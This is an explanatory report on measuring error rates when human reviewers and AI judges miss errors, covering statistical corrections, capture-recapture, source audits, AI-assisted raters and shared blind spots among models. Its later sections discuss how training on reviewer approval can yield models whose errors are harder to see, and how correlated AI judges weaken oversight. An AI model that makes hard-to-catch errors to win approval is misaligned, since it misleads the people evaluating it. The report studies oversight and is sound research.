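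Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%. In an earlier study, the test had caught 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1% of uninfected people. Correcting for these errors gives an infection rate of 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the false alarm rate came from only 32 uninfected people.

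In the invented example with false alarms, the reviewers reported 6.35% for the model's text. The correction with the right detection rate gives

(6.35 − 5) / (20 − 5) = 9%

Suppose the evaluator has measured the detection rate only on human text and uses that 50% instead:

(6.35 − 5) / (50 − 5) = 3%

The evaluator would conclude that people make almost six times as many errors as the model. The uncorrected ratio of 2.0 was closer to the truth.

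Lee and colleagues show that one set of a judge's error rates can be reused on new texts with a different share of errors, as long as the judge's chance of a mistake depends only on whether an item is right or wrong. Reuse avoids the expense of measuring the rates again, but the condition fails if a model's errors are harder to catch than a person's.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison can then rank two models in the wrong order. Two AI judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of rates put it 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant.

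The judges were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma 3's. The difference between their detection and false alarm rates, which the correction divides by, was 38 and 53 points for Qwen but 9 and 18 points for Gemma 3. When Fiedler measured the rates separately for each model, the correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but the intervals became too wide to be useful. One ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

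An evaluator comparing people with models therefore has to measure detection rates separately for each. Edwards and colleagues give the same advice for comparing groups of patients, unless there is good reason to think a test works equally well in both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and recommends measuring the rates for every pair of model and judge.

Correcting a score for the reviewer's error rates doesn't help when the reviewer finds nothing, even if those rates are accurate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with AI agents that handled transactions. In one batch it reported none, so the corrected defect rate was zero or below, although people had confirmed 23 defects.

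### Planted errors

Planting errors in a text is the quickest way to measure a detection rate, because the researchers know how many they planted. Researchers have done this with peer reviewers and legal checkers. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. If researchers plant the same errors in human and model texts, they learn whether the surrounding prose affects detection, but not whether the errors that models make are harder to catch.

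Real errors are better material. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from inspections of software requirements documents at a NASA centre. The experimenters had put back into the documents defects that the writers had originally made or that developers had discovered later. The experiment proposed earlier would do the same with misquotations from unreviewed drafts.

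### Two independent reviewers

Two reviewers can estimate the number of errors in a text without anyone knowing it in advance. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, analyses a method that the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975. If one proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and c of these are the same, then

total errors ≈ a × b / c

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors and another finds 24, with 12 in common. The first reviewer caught 12 of the 24 errors that the second found, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If 30 errors are half of the total, the estimated total is 60. The two reviewers found 42 different errors, so about 18 remain. By the same reasoning, the second reviewer's detection rate is 40%. Biologists call this method *capture-recapture* and use it to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals they catch again.

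The method fails when both reviewers miss the same errors. If the text also contained 40 misquotations that nobody could notice without opening the sources, the reviewers' counts would not change. The estimate would still be 60 errors when there were 100, and the reviewers' real detection rates would be 30% and 24%. Tierney (1983) warned in *The hazards of optimal proofreading* that calculations based on a single fixed detection rate can be extremely misleading if some misprints are harder to spot than others.

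If two equally good reviewers find the same errors difficult, the size of the mistake depends on m, their average detection rate, and v, its variance across errors. With enough text, the estimate comes to this share of the true total:

m² / (m² + v)

In the earlier example of selection by approval, 30% of a model's outputs were wrong, and reviewers caught 70% of the visible errors and 10% of the hidden ones. Two such reviewers would estimate an error rate of 22.7%. After one round of selection, the true rate was 19.2%, but they would estimate 11.0%. They would think training had halved the error rate, when the actual reduction was about a third.

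Results from real inspections are also discouraging. Briand and colleagues found that capture-recapture usually underestimated the number of defects, and that no version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the version they recommended typically gave an estimate 27% too low, even though it allows for some defects being harder to find. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. Most journals use only two or three reviewers. Someone would also have to check the reviewers' flags against the sources before making an estimate, because false alarms would distort the count.

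The estimate is sound if one of the two reviewers works independently and catches every kind of error equally well, even if the other misses everything subtle. A person who opens the cited sources comes closest to meeting these conditions.

### Source checks on a random sample

Auditors can choose claims at random and compare each with its source. The number of claims they need is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

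where p is the expected error rate and the margin is for a 95% confidence interval. To measure a rate of 9% to within 3 points either way, they would have to check about 350 claims. A rate of 17% would take about 600. If they only wanted an 80% chance of showing that the two rates differ, about 275 claims of each kind would do.

Measuring detection takes more work. Reviewers first read the claims as usual, and auditors then count how many of the errors the reviewers flagged. Only wrong claims count toward the detection rate. To measure a rate of 20% to within 10 points, the auditors need about 62 errors, and therefore about 690 of the model's claims. For a rate of 50% in the human text, they need 96 errors and about 565 claims.

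That makes about 1,250 source checks. Smith and Cumberledge took two months to check 250 citations in science journals, so at their pace the audit would take ten months. Counting only major errors would take longer because they are rarer, though checkers can judge them more consistently.

Reading checks take less work than source checks, but they may give very little information about the error rate. In the invented example with false alarms, an evaluator who knew the reviewers' exact detection and false alarm rates could use their verdicts on 1,000 of the model's claims to estimate an error rate of 9%, plus or minus 10 points. Auditors could get the same precision by checking the sources of 31 claims. Reviewers do better on the human text, where 1,000 verdicts give the same precision as about 260 source checks.

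An evaluator can also combine an audit with a judge's verdicts. PPI++, one method that Fiedler tested, starts from the error rate in an audited sample of each model's answers and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers. It gives the verdicts little weight if they matched the audit poorly. On maths questions, where Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were almost equally accurate, the estimated difference was within 1.2 points of the true one. On the biology questions, the method correctly ranked Gemma 3 higher but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8.

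### Automated detection of quotation errors

Large audits would be affordable if software could reliably compare claims with their sources. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*. They used 1,182 short scientific claims from SciFact, each paired with the abstract of a paper, and 222 of the journal citations that Smith and Cumberledge had checked.

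The researchers measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision and has a maximum of 100%. The best score on SciFact for claims that the source contradicted was 85.6%. The closest category among the real citations also included partly supported claims, and the best score for it was 29.4%.

Real citation sentences are messier than SciFact's single claims, and their support may be anywhere in a long paper. One model scored lower with the full text (10.9%) than with the abstract and ten selected sentences (19.3%). Another model, before extra training, labeled 87% of a set of SciFact claims as supported. It accepted a claim about vitamin B12 even though the abstract never mentioned the vitamin, much as legal checkers accepted pages that were merely on the right topic.

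The real citations probably included no more than about 30 errors, so the scores are imprecise. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But a checker's score on tidy claims clearly doesn't predict how well it will do on real citations. An evaluator also can't use an F1 score in the Rogan–Gladen correction, which needs separate detection and false alarm rates.

### AI help for human raters

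Software can help reviewers instead of replacing them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time.

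People were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried different kinds of help on the difficult sentences. When raters saw only the search results and selected evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker's verdict was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong. When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, they did even better where it was right but significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Combining the fact-checker with raters who saw only the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

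In a later round, the raters had more practice and did better on their own. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing everything, including the verdict and the fact-checker's confidence, reduced it. An evaluator therefore can't measure reviewers' detection rate once and rely on it indefinitely.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a larger experiment with 416 raters and 3,957 questions. The questions covered facts, deception, unsafe plans by AI agents and other topics. Some raters saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with a short argument for each. Others worked through subtasks that Gemini had set out and mostly filled in. Each result below is based on the majority answer of three raters.

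| Accuracy | No help | Suggested answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans that raters should reject | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

The raters corrected far fewer of the models' errors but did better on questions that the models had got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. With subtasks, average accuracy rose while detection of unsafe plans fell, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed this decline.

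Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not prove the help caused these changes. The helpers also could not search, which may explain some of the poor results on factual questions. But raters seemed to trust bad suggestions. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of raters who chose a suggestion picked the right one. The raters did not know which answer Sonnet preferred.

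Critiques written by models have a mixed record too. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which critiques code, was better at finding problems than individual people, but people working with it could not outperform CriticGPT on its own. Jain and colleagues also mention a trade-off between finding more problems and inventing some, which would increase false alarms.

### Shared blind spots

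A second reviewer adds little if they miss the same errors as the first. If two reviewers catch the same 60% of errors, together they catch only 60%. Capture-recapture would then suggest that no errors remain, because each reviewer found everything the other found.

AI checkers tend to make similar mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors coincided on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. They found 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, but about 0.41 between people and either model. An unaided person is therefore a more independent second reviewer than another company's model. Reviewers could preserve this independence by recording their own verdict before they see the AI's, which Shi and colleagues think is worth testing.

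In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. The effect was strongest when the judge and the model came from the same company. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company. The two studies measured different things, so they do not directly conflict, but choosing a checker from another company is evidently not enough to avoid shared errors.

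Better models do not necessarily solve the problem either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested whether judges preferred answers that a model had improved with a user's feedback. For a small model's answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the improved version 80.8% of the time, while the small model did so 67.6% of the time when judging its own answers. For a larger model's answers, Gemini and the larger model itself both scored about 54%, barely better than chance. An outside judge seems to help most when it is much more capable than the model that wrote the answers.

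Similar training may be part of the reason, but nobody has isolated the effect of preference training. In *Great Models Think Alike*, the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but that training often combines human preferences with other methods. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that both made errors in the same places. Its possible explanations include shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not separate them. None of these studies tested misquotations specifically, so it is unknown how far AI writers and checkers share blind spots about citations.

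### Approval in training and in testing

Human approval can influence both the errors a model makes and the errors its developer counts. A model trained on approval may make errors that are hard to see, but its score will be accurate if the developer tests it with source checks. Training on feedback from people who open the sources may produce a better model, but the score may still be misleading if the developer tests the model by approval.

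Using reviewer approval both to train a model and to evaluate it is riskier because reviewers miss the same errors in each. In one of Wen and colleagues' story experiments, reviewers approved more of the model's answers after training although its accuracy had not improved, so an evaluation based on approval would have indicated clear progress. The same can happen with an automated checker if a developer rewards a model for satisfying the checker and then evaluates the model with that checker or one that misses similar errors.

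Testing can also select for hidden errors without any preference training. Suppose two versions of a model each misreport 9% of their claims, but reviewers catch 20% of the errors in one version and 10% in the other. If the reviewers raise no false alarms, they will report error rates of 1.8% and 0.9%. A developer who releases the version with the lower reported rate will release the one whose errors are harder to catch. Checking a large enough sample of claims against their sources would show that the two versions are equally accurate.
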